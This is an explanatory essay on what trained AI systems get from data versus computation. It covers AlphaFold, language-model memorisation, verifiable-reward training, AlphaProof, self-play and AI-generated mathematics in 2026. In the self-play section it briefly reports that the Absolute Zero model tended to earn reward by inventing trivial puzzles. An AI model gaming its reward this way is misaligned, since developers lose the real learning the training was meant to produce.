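In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues showed that a protein they had unfolded could fold itself up again. The sequence must therefore contain what the protein needs to find its shape, at least for proteins like this one. Anfinsen later proposed that a chain settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which roughly means the most stable one. If *s* is the sequence and *x* is a possible arrangement of the atoms, then

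folded shape = the *x* with the lowest *E*(*s*, *x*)

where *E* is the free energy under normal conditions in the body. Predicting the shape this way involves two jobs. One is to calculate *E* accurately enough for any given arrangement, and the other is to search an enormous number of arrangements for the lowest value.

The equations of quantum mechanics give *E* in principle, but Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021) explain in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* that solving them for a folding protein is impossible on today's computers. Researchers instead use **molecular dynamics**, in which a program estimates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance according to Newton's laws, and repeats. Each step usually covers about two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond takes about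 500 billion steps.

Molecular dynamics has folded some small proteins from scratch. As of 2021, Bouatta and colleagues put the limit at proteins of 10 to 80 residues, even on purpose-built computers, and many proteins have several hundred. The force estimates are also approximate and mostly ignore quantum effects, so a simulation can go wrong even with enough computing power to finish. *Starting at Go* recounts that by around 2010 researchers were turning to statistics on related sequences, because it had become clear that physics alone wouldn't give atomic accuracy without a revolutionary advance such as quantum computing.

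Two famous arguments that the search is hopeless are weaker than they look. In the 1960s Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein chain has far too many possible shapes to try at random. By one later estimate, a random search would take a protein of 100 residues about 10<sup>52</sup> years. But simple proteins mostly fold within milliseconds to seconds, so they don't search at random. The usual explanation is that the energy falls fairly steadily towards the final shape, like the sides of a funnel, and a simulation can follow the same slope.

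The other argument comes from complexity theory. In a toy model, the chain lies on a grid, each residue either avoids water or doesn't, and a fold scores a point for each pair of water-avoiding residues that are side by side but not consecutive on the chain. Computer scientists have proved that finding the best-scoring fold is **NP-hard**. A fast method that worked for every chain would also provide fast methods for many other problems, such as planning delivery routes, for which nobody has found one. But NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so most chains could still be easy to solve, including those in living things. A protein that folds too slowly is useless to a cell, so evolution has presumably kept chains that fold easily. Also, some proteins, including ones that viruses use to enter cells, aren't always in their lowest-energy state, so finding that state wouldn't always give the right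 answer.

Measuring a protein's shape, rather than calculating it, takes months to years of painstaking work per structure, according to Jumper's team. Laboratories have found the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein with 384 residues in about a minute on one graphics processor, not counting the time to look up related sequences.

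A laboratory can measure a protein's shape, unlike the factors of a large number, because the molecules have already done the folding that a simulation would imitate. If a protein follows Anfinsen's rule, someone who knows its sequence and the laws of physics but not its shape has a computation gap. Measured structures of such proteins are stored answers to calculations, like tables of solved chess endings.

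### What physics alone leaves open

The sequences found in nature, however, can't be worked out from the laws of physics alone, even with unlimited computation. A chain of 100 residues could have any of about 10<sup>130</sup> sequences, and living things use a minute fraction of them. The ones a particular soil bacterium carries depend on which mutations happened, which creatures survived and where they lived. Someone who had only the laws of physics would have to collect a soil sample to learn the bacterium's genes.

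So the alignment contains facts that no calculation from physics could provide, but AlphaFold uses them to answer a question whose answer physics may already determine. Someone who wants to know which bridges in a region can carry a 40-tonne lorry could work it out from the engineers' drawings or look at records of which lorries have crossed safely. The records include history that the drawings don't, such as the date of each crossing, but each bridge's design had already fixed its strength. Similarly, an alignment records which variants of a protein survived, and these variants contain clues about which residues touch.

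Whether AlphaFold's data are facts or a shortcut depends on the question. If someone has the sequence of a human protein and wants its shape, the sequences of related proteins save computation. But computation cannot replace sequence data when the question is which proteins a bacterium makes, because the sequences are the answer.

The sequence alone may also not determine the shape. A protein can change shape when the temperature changes or when it attaches to another molecule, and some proteins have no fixed shape. Without specified conditions, the question of a protein's shape has no single answer, and more computation won't help. AlphaFold 2 has no input for these conditions. It predicts the shape most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. Most of that archive comes from crystals, so, as Bouatta and colleagues point out, this is the shape a protein takes under conditions in which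 it is likely to crystallize.

This tendency often helps. In one of the contest's proteins, AlphaFold correctly arranged the residues that hold a zinc atom, although it doesn't predict the zinc. A calculation for the bare chain in water might well have got this wrong, because the zinc helps to hold the residues in place. Training had in effect supplied the missing fact that proteins with this pattern usually bind zinc. But the same tendency can mislead someone studying a protein under unusual conditions.

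### Signs of a learned energy function

If AlphaFold has only stored a large number of shapes, it will be unreliable on proteins whose shapes don't resemble those. If it has learned an approximation to *E*, it should do better on such proteins. Roney and Ovchinnikov proposed that it has learned such an approximation and needs the alignment mainly for the search. On this view, the alignment puts the network close to the right shape, and the later layers adjust the details to lower the energy. They use "energy" loosely, for any score that is best near the true shape, and don't claim that the network calculates a physical free energy.

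To test the idea, they took 133 proteins with known shapes and thousands of wrong or partly wrong versions of each, called decoys. They gave AlphaFold each protein's sequence and one decoy at a time as a template, but no alignment. They also hid the decoy's sequence and most of its side chains (the parts that differ between amino acids), so that AlphaFold couldn't just match one sequence with another. Then they combined AlphaFold's confidence in its output with a measure of how closely the output resembled the decoy, and checked whether this score ranked the decoys correctly.

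AlphaFold was very good at judging shapes that it couldn't find by itself. The correlation between its ranking of the decoys and their true quality averaged 0.925, where 1 is a perfect match. DeepAccNet, a neural network built for this task, scored 0.831, and the energy formula in Rosetta, an established program based largely on physics, scored 0.760. AlphaFold also did better than every specialised method on proteins from the 2020 contest, which were not in its training data.

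Roney and Ovchinnikov then tried to replace the alignment with more search. They linked two copies of AlphaFold, so that one proposed shapes and the other scored them, and repeatedly adjusted the first copy's input to raise the score. For 50 of 123 proteins, this improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 over an ordinary prediction without an alignment. For others, the search got stuck on a bad shape. The extra search used no new data, so the successes are direct evidence that some of what an alignment provides can be computed.

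Gut and Lemmin (2024), in *Dissecting AlphaFold2’s capabilities with limited sequence information*, tested the idea by damaging the templates. In one experiment they flattened each protein onto a plane and gave AlphaFold the flat version along with the sequence. AlphaFold restored much of the missing depth, raising the average TM-score from 0.49 to 0.86. When they flattened the protein onto a line, the score reached only 0.44. AlphaFold also placed side chains about as accurately as a standard program when given the backbone and a rough guess at where each side chain begins. Gut and Lemmin conclude that it has learned an energy function that works best for interactions between neighbouring parts of a protein. It seems to need help with the overall arrangement.

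### Training on fewer structures

Ahdritz and colleagues built OpenFold, a public copy of AlphaFold 2, and trained it on different amounts of data. They measured accuracy with lDDT, which compares the distances between nearby atoms in the predicted and measured shapes. A perfect score is 1. With all the data, OpenFold reached 0.83. With 10,000 randomly chosen protein chains, less than a tenth of the total, it passed 0.81 after a short training run. With only 1,000 chains, it reached 0.64. The first AlphaFold had trained on over 100,000 chains, and its typical score in a 2018 contest was slightly lower than that.

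They also removed whole families of shapes from the training data. Proteins contain two common building patterns, spirals called helices and flat arrangements of strands called sheets. A standard classification sorts proteins by how much of each they contain, then into finer groups, down to about 1,400 basic layouts. The team trained networks on some of these groups and tested all the networks on the same recent proteins.

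| Structures in the training set | lDDT |
|---|---|
| All layouts, apart from 100 kept back for testing | 0.806 |
| Half of those layouts | 0.786 |
| A tenth | 0.678 |
| A twentieth | 0.567 |
| Mostly helices | 0.689 |
| Mostly sheets | 0.713 |

The variety of the structures matters more than their number. A network trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the layouts did worse than one trained on 5,000 random chains. Still, a network that had seen almost no sheets could predict roughly where the strands of a sheet should go, although it didn't place the atoms precisely enough for standard software to recognise them as a sheet.

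A thousand stored shapes couldn't by themselves account for these scores, so the network must learn something general, but the experiment doesn't show that it learns physics. Every network still had alignments, which show which residues touch, and turning a list of contacts into a shape is largely geometry. The mostly-helix training set also contained a few sheets. Ahdritz and colleagues report that networks trained this briefly lack the energy function that Roney and Ovchinnikov found in the finished AlphaFold. OpenFold reaches about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of its training, so a network can evidently predict shapes quite well before it can assess their quality without an alignment.

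### Proteins with two shapes

Some proteins have two stable shapes and switch between them, for example when they attach to another molecule. A program that had learned *E* should find both. Chakravarty and Schafer's team collected 92 of these **fold-switching** proteins. Both shapes of each protein were in the public archive, so they were probably also in the training data of the AlphaFold 2 version the team used.

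With its usual settings, AlphaFold 2 found both shapes for 11 of the 92 proteins. AlphaFold 3 found both for 7, even though the team gave it as many of the attached molecules as its website allowed. The best special method, which runs AlphaFold 2 on small clusters of related sequences, found both for 18. All the methods together found both for 32, after more than 280,000 predictions. The team then tested seven proteins whose second shape was not in the training data. Roughly another 280,000 predictions produced one success, for the closest relative of a protein whose two shapes AlphaFold had probably trained on.

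The clearest sign of memorisation comes from RfaH, a bacterial protein that helps control which genes are active. One end is a bundle of helices while the protein is at rest, but becomes a sheet when the protein attaches to its target. This end also forms a sheet when made by itself. The team gave AlphaFold 2 only the sequence of this end, with no alignment and a single pass through the network, and it predicted helices in all 25 attempts. A good energy function should have favoured the sheet, so AlphaFold had probably linked the sequence to the resting protein in its training data. When the team gave it the whole protein with an alignment, the first pass predicted a sheet for this end, but later passes changed it to helices, even though the alignment still supported the sheet.

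Chakravarty and colleagues also used Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking method to compare the two shapes of each protein. It ranked the more stable shape higher half the time, no better than chance.

This test is harder than the earlier one, which may partly explain why their results seem to conflict. Most decoys are bad shapes, while both shapes of a fold-switching protein are good ones and may have almost the same energy. A rough energy function could easily separate good shapes from bad ones and still be too imprecise to rank two good ones. The test on new proteins also included only seven, five of which were relatives of RfaH. For another of the seven, Chakravarty and colleagues mention a newer sampling method that did find the missing shape. None of this explains the RfaH result, though, where AlphaFold confidently favored a shape that the isolated piece doesn't take.

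Researchers have since tested the idea with more control over the training data. The network CFold has AlphaFold 2's design, but its developers trained it on only one shape of each protein that has several. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, it correctly predicted 57% of the shapes they had left out. These successes involved small or moderate changes, such as one part of a protein swinging relative to another. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, tested CFold on fold-switching proteins. The 2026 review reports that it consistently failed on those whose second shape it hadn't trained on.

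AlphaFold has most likely learned a rough, mostly local energy function and memorised the shapes of some proteins, which it relies on when the alignment is missing or two shapes are hard to tell apart. Whether it memorised a shape is a separate question from whether the shape could have been computed. Physics usually determines even a memorised shape, so memorising it stores the result of a calculation. Memorisation matters because it doesn't carry over to new proteins, just as memorising that 43 × 37 is 1,591 doesn't teach someone to multiply 44 by 38.

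AlphaFold's shortcut also leaves out most of what a simulation would reveal, such as the order in which the parts of a protein fold and where the chain gets stuck. AlphaFold predicts only the final shape, and the changing shapes inside its network don't show how the protein really folds. For this reason Bouatta and colleagues compare AlphaFold to a new laboratory technique, not to a theory of folding. Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, goes further and argues that humans have no access to whatever principles its predictions depend on. That claim looks too strong, because Roney and Ovchinnikov identified part of what the network does by testing it from outside, although nobody has yet turned their finding into a formula a chemist could use.

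### Training data that a computer calculated

Chemists also train neural networks on calculated rather than measured data. An **interatomic model** takes the positions of atoms and predicts their total energy and the force on each one. To make its training data, researchers choose many arrangements of atoms and use quantum mechanics to calculate the energy and forces for each. Open Molecules 2025, a large public dataset from a project led by researchers at Meta, consists of such calculations. Once trained, the network gives similar answers far more quickly, so it can supply the forces for a molecular dynamics simulation that would take too long to run with quantum mechanics at every step.

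The answers that an interatomic model learns from are all shortcuts for calculations. Anyone with the same equations and enough computing power could reproduce them without a laboratory. In this respect the model is closer to AlphaZero than to AlphaFold. People still choose which molecules to include in the training data, often ones they know exist. This choice affects where the model is accurate, but not the right answer for any particular arrangement of atoms.

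Such calculations now work for whole proteins. *A quantum-mechanical framework for million-atom scale biological systems* (2026) reports energy calculations for three shapes that AlphaFold had predicted, each surrounded by a thin layer of water. The largest had 1,447 residues. Regions with high energy are likely to be unstable or wrong, so the calculation can check a prediction without relying on AlphaFold's training data. This is feasible because the calculation evaluates one proposed shape, whereas finding the shape this way would mean evaluating a huge number of them.

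Unlike the rules of chess, these calculations are approximate. The protein study uses the Hartree–Fock method, which treats each electron as if it responded only to the average effect of the others. A network trained on the results will also learn the errors of this approximation. More exact methods can find some of these errors, but the computation they require grows so quickly with the number of atoms that for a large protein it may be easier to measure the real molecule.

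## Which of a language model's answers rest on stored facts, and which on computation?

Human writing gives a language model at least three kinds of material. The first is arbitrary facts, such as Marie Curie's birthday, which nobody could deduce without some record of it. The second is records of computations people have already done, such as proofs, worked solutions and annotated chess games. A reader with unlimited computation could do without these, but they save everyone else a lot of work. The third is patterns that carry over to new cases. For example, someone who has seen enough sums worked out can add two numbers that nobody has added before.

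A language model's answer doesn't show whether the model recalled it or computed it. A model that gives 1,591 for 43 × 37 may have seen that product many times, or it may have multiplied. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for this difference in the training documents using influence functions, which estimate how a model's probability of giving an answer would change if a particular document were left out of its training.

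For factual questions, the most influential training documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, the influential documents rarely contained the answer. They tended to show the method, as a formula or code, and the same documents influenced the answers to many questions of the same type. The team could check only a small sample of the training text, but the results suggest that the models recalled individual facts for the factual questions and used general methods for the mathematical ones.

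### How many facts fit in a model

Researchers have measured how many bits of information each parameter, or adjustable number, in a neural network can hold. For *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) created biographies of imaginary people. They chose each person's birth date, birthplace, university, employer and other details at random from fixed lists, so they could calculate exactly how much information each fact contained. For example, 12 months, 28 days and 200 years give 67,200 possible birth dates, so each date contains about 16 bits.

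They trained models of many sizes on these biographies and used the prediction errors to work out how many bits each model had learned. The models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Adding a lot of useless text to the training data made the models store far fewer of the facts that appeared 100 times.

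In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. If a set of strings contains a million random bits, and someone with the model's predictions needs only 400,000 more bits to reconstruct them, the model must hold the other 600,000. As the team added more strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on ordinary text memorised particular passages until they were nearly full, then memorised less of each passage and relied more on general patterns.

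Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 60,000 gigabytes of text at about four bytes per token. Under these limits, it could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, at 3.6 bits per parameter, and 2 gigabytes at 2 bits. Even the higher figure allows only one bit of storage for every 520 tokens. Text is repetitive, but it doesn't compress nearly that well, so the model must have lost most of the details.

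A model will probably retain a fact that thousands of pages repeat, but probably not one that appears on a single page. If it has lost someone's birthday, and nothing else it has stored implies the date, more reasoning can't recover it. The model then has an information gap, even though the date was in its training data. It would need to look the date up, which many current models can do by searching the web.

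### Stored facts that a model can't use

Even a stored fact may be hard to retrieve. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could complete the statement when given the composer's name, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

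The same thing happened with real people. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Pfeiffer's son. Overall, it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

The likely cause is that training on "A is B" adjusts the network to predict B after A, but not A after B. Models do much better when the question includes the statement. So the difficulty is in finding the statement, since the information isn't missing and reversing a sentence takes almost no computation. Later researchers have reduced the problem by training models on text in both directions.

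Questions that combine two facts cause a similar problem. To name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, you need to know that he died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as whom someone married and where that spouse was born. The models could recall each fact, but did no better than chance when they had to name the spouse's birthplace without writing anything first. They usually succeeded if they could write out the intermediate step.

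Written steps help because a network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. Its layers run in order, and a fact needed for the second step may be stored in a layer that has already run by the time the first step is finished. Writing down the result of the first step, such as "86", lets the network start again from its first layer with that number as an input.

Newer models can work through more steps before they write anything. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts*, tested models on questions like the one about Tesla and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got about 10% of the two-step questions right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 60% of them and 34% of the three-step ones. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. This limit matters less in ordinary use, since models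 can now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Models can also combine facts during training without anyone asking them to. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and a city labelled "City 50337". No document identified the city. Afterwards, the models could often say that it was Paris and answer questions about its food, without written reasoning. Such inference was less reliable with smaller models and more complicated patterns.

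The way networks are trained may explain why they can learn to treat City 50337 as Paris but fail on two-step questions. Treating City 50337 as Paris improves the predictions for each of those documents, so training rewards it. But when one document says whom Anna married and another says where he was born, working out where Anna's husband comes from doesn't make either document easier to predict.

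### Training with an automatic checker

After a model has learned from text, developers can add computation through **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards**. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the correct solutions more likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. The two right attempts score 0.75 above average, so training raises the probability of each token in them. The other six score 0.25 below average, so training lowers the probability of their tokens. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

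In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied this method to a model trained only on text, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. The model's score on a set of American competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it learned to write much longer solutions. The method therefore adds computation both during training and whenever the model answers a question.

Training a language model on right-or-wrong marks adds very little outside information, because each mark provides at most one bit. In mathematics and programming, a computer could usually have worked out even that bit, although developers often save effort by using an existing answer key.

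### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, combines human text with a search like AlphaZero's. It works in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the system.

Proving a theorem in Lean resembles a one-player game. The position is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a command that simplifies one of them or splits it into parts. AlphaProof's network, which has about 3 billion parameters, takes the position as input, suggests moves, and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. A tree search uses these outputs to look for a complete proof. If Lean accepts the proof, the network trains on it and suggests better moves in the next search.

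Human text is much more useful here than in chess. A chess program that plays at random still finishes its games and learns from the results, but a program that tries random commands in Lean will almost never complete an interesting proof, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. AlphaProof's developers therefore trained the network first on text and code, and then on steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.

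AlphaProof also needed problems to practise on, so the team collected about a million in ordinary language and used a language model to translate them into about 80 million statements in Lean. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is usually still a definite mathematical statement, and AlphaProof could learn by trying to prove or disprove it.

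| Ingredient | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Lean's logic and its library of definitions | People |
| About 300,000 proof steps to imitate | Proofs that people wrote |
| About a million practice problems | Human text |
| About 80 million formal statements | A language model's translations of those problems |
| Proofs and disproofs of the formal statements | Search, with Lean checking |
| Easier and related versions of a hard problem | A language model |
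| Proofs of the competition problems | Search, with Lean checking |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of more than 600 contestants solved. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, both from DeepMind, together scored 28 of 42 points, the standard of a silver medal. People first translated the contest problems into Lean. AlphaProof then worked for two to three days on each problem it solved, while students get nine hours for all six. As it worked, it generated many variations of the problem and continued to train on them.

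The human material in the table consisted of definitions, problems and examples of good technique. It included no arbitrary facts that AlphaProof's proofs depended on. AlphaProof couldn't have deduced the definitions, because they fix what a question means, but the answers followed from them. The examples gave AlphaProof a head start, as human games did for AlphaGo.

### Self-play without human problems

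In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) also tried to do without problems written by humans. A single language model invents programming puzzles and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. In each puzzle, the model has to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a list of examples. The reward for inventing a puzzle is zero if the model's attempts to solve it all succeed or all fail. Otherwise the reward is one minus the success rate, so it is 0.75 for a puzzle the model solves a quarter of the time.

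A version with 7 billion parameters improved by about 10 points on average across tests of programming and mathematics. It slightly outperformed similar models trained on problems chosen by experts. But the "zero" applies only to this last stage of training. The team started from Qwen2.5, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained on about 18 trillion tokens of text. The experiment shows that a model can make better use of its earlier training by practising on puzzles it creates itself.

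This kind of improvement tends not to last. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, review several systems that improved quickly and then stalled or got worse. Absolute Zero's model, for example, tended to invent trivial programs that return their input. To find out why, Liu, Qi and colleagues repeated its set-up on a small scale and estimated the puzzles' epiplexity, which is roughly how much structure a model of limited size can learn from them. They based the estimate on how much a model's predictions improved as it trained.

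The puzzles that asked for a program contained much more to learn than the other two types, and better models invented more instructive puzzles. As solvers increased in size, they found more to learn in the same puzzles, then less. The researchers attribute the decline to the largest solvers memorising instead of looking for patterns. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount left to learn fluctuated sharply rather than rising steadily, while the solver got worse and the puzzles became repetitive.

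As remedies, Liu and colleagues propose that developers keep the model's inventing and checking abilities in step with its solving ability, increase the model's size or thinking time, and have the system look for new material outside itself. They argue that a closed system can't get beyond the information it already contains. This is true of facts about the world, but it can't be the whole explanation for programming puzzles, because running new programs could keep producing new results indefinitely.

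AlphaZero was also a closed system, and it became superhuman, probably because a stronger chess opponent automatically sets harder problems that all bear on winning. A model that invents puzzles has no such opponent, and it can earn its reward with puzzles that are tedious rather than instructive. The experiments were small, and the researchers note that epiplexity is a new measure that few others have tested.

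### New abilities or old ones?

Some researchers doubt that training with a checker teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after this training. They measured pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with a few hundred the original models caught up and often solved more problems.

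A made-up case shows how both can be true. Say the original model solves problem A in 50% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A 98% of the time and never solves B. Its average score with one attempt has risen from 26% to 49%. But with 256 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, since its chance of solving B at least once is

1 − 0.98<sup>256</sup> ≈ 99.4%

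while the trained model can still solve only A. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce. Copying solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, did extend what it could solve.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a Qwen model with random rewards raised its score on a standard mathematics test by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so they must have brought out something the model had already learned. The method didn't work on models from other developers, which suggests that results from Qwen models alone may be misleading.

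One reply is that pass@*k* overstates the original models' ability because it counts lucky guesses. Answers in one popular contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if another language model judged its reasoning to be right too. On this measure, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts.

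Others have trained for longer or on different tasks. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia ran the training for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems, and their model learned to solve some puzzles that the original model never solved, however many attempts it was given. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for combining two of them. It learned to combine more than two, which it had not practised. Rewarding it only for single operations didn't have this effect.

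The studies suggest that short training on familiar problems mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and that longer training can combine them into new ones. But even if Yue and colleagues were right about every case, the training would still close a computation gap. A model that finds a proof once in 256 attempts has all the information it needs, but lacks the computation to make the other attempts and check them. Training does much of that computation in advance, as it did for AlphaZero.

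### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has written down, so solving a problem listed as open suggests computation, provided the listing is correct. *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found ten existing papers that contained the answers.

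Much stronger evidence came a year later, on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed model that it had not made public. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model.

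If a theorem has a proof, anyone with unlimited computation could find it by listing every possible proof in order of length and checking each one. Proving a theorem therefore requires no new facts about the world, unlike establishing a claim about a protein in an unstudied bacterium. It does require definitions and earlier theorems, which the model presumably learned from human text. Human text may also supply ideas. In September, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, two mathematicians who were working on it alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

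OpenAI included Lean versions of many proofs. Infobae, citing the repository, reports them for about 42% of the main results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports them for about a third of all the results. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers, and it revised 14 more. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

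Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes didn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably a correct solution anyway. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026).

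On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how much computation certain problems require. According to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, OpenAI says that it has checked this proof in Lean and that faster practical methods would take much more research.

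Another of the three is a 1,147-page manuscript on the quantum theories behind particle physics. A committee of physicists held it back for about a month before releasing it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, notes that in reviewing the central part, the committee mainly checked that the Lean version agrees with the prose. The post also disputes OpenAI's claim that one construction completes the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, because the construction leaves out the Higgs field. A proof checker such as Lean can't settle that objection, because whether mathematics describes the particles in our universe depends on measurements.

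Machines can now check proofs that no person could read, as long as the formal statement is clear. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. His proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups that maintain Lean and its library certified both the statement and the proof within a day, using several independent checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written versions of Lean's checker in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

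Translating ordinary proofs into Lean has also become much faster. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the company said in November that it could do this in 30 hours. The same article reports that the start-up Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. The proofs that language models learn from therefore contain some mistakes, but a computer can find and correct them without outside data, which it could not do for a wrong birthday.

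Many of October's manuscripts may soon have machine-checked proofs too, but someone must still notice what the proofs contain. On 24 November OpenAI published a long preprint on multiplying matrices. Two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, found that an intermediate step in it would answer a question open since the early 1970s. The question is how large a circuit must be to detect duplicates in a list. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not announced this result and that, according to Zamir, it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed its importance. As of early December, nobody had fully verified the result.

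## Can information and computation in a trained model be measured on one scale?

AlphaZero's chess network has tens of millions of adjustable numbers, which take up megabytes of storage. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and that the training program is also short. The rules, the program and a random seed are enough to generate the network, so by classical measures of information, training added almost nothing, even though it turned a program that moved at random into one that beat Stockfish.

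### Why computation seems unable to add information

A theorem called the **data processing inequality** makes the puzzle sharper. It uses **mutual information**, written *I*(*X*; *W*), which is the number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces someone's uncertainty about *W*, on average. If someone computes *Y* from *X*, perhaps with the help of random numbers that have nothing to do with *W*, then

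*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*)

Suppose *W* is a car's number plate, *X* is a blurred photo of it, and *Y* is a copy of the photo sharpened on a computer. The copy can't narrow down the plate any further than the photo can, because any method of reading the plate from the copy also works on the photo if you sharpen it first.

A self-play program computes its games from the rules and some random numbers, so the games can't contain any information about the best move that the rules lacked. Similar limits apply to the classical measures of information. Running data through a fixed procedure can't raise its Shannon entropy, and can raise its Kolmogorov complexity only by about the length of the procedure.

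All of this is true, but a player can still learn from the games, because the argument ignores the computation needed to sharpen the photo. A player with unlimited computation could work out the best move from the rules alone. A real player can't, so the games may help a great deal. A measure of what AlphaZero learned has to account for how much computation the learner can do.

### Logical depth and usable information

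In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring the work behind an object by its **logical depth**, the number of steps that a nearly shortest program takes to produce it. A million coin flips have little depth, because the shortest program more or less lists them and finishes quickly, and a million zeros also have little depth. AlphaZero's network may have a lot, because the only known short program for producing it takes years of chip time, although nobody can rule out an equally short program that runs faster.

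Logical depth measures how long an object takes to produce, but not how much there is to learn from it. Two programs might run equally long, yet one prints something full of patterns while the other prints what looks like noise.

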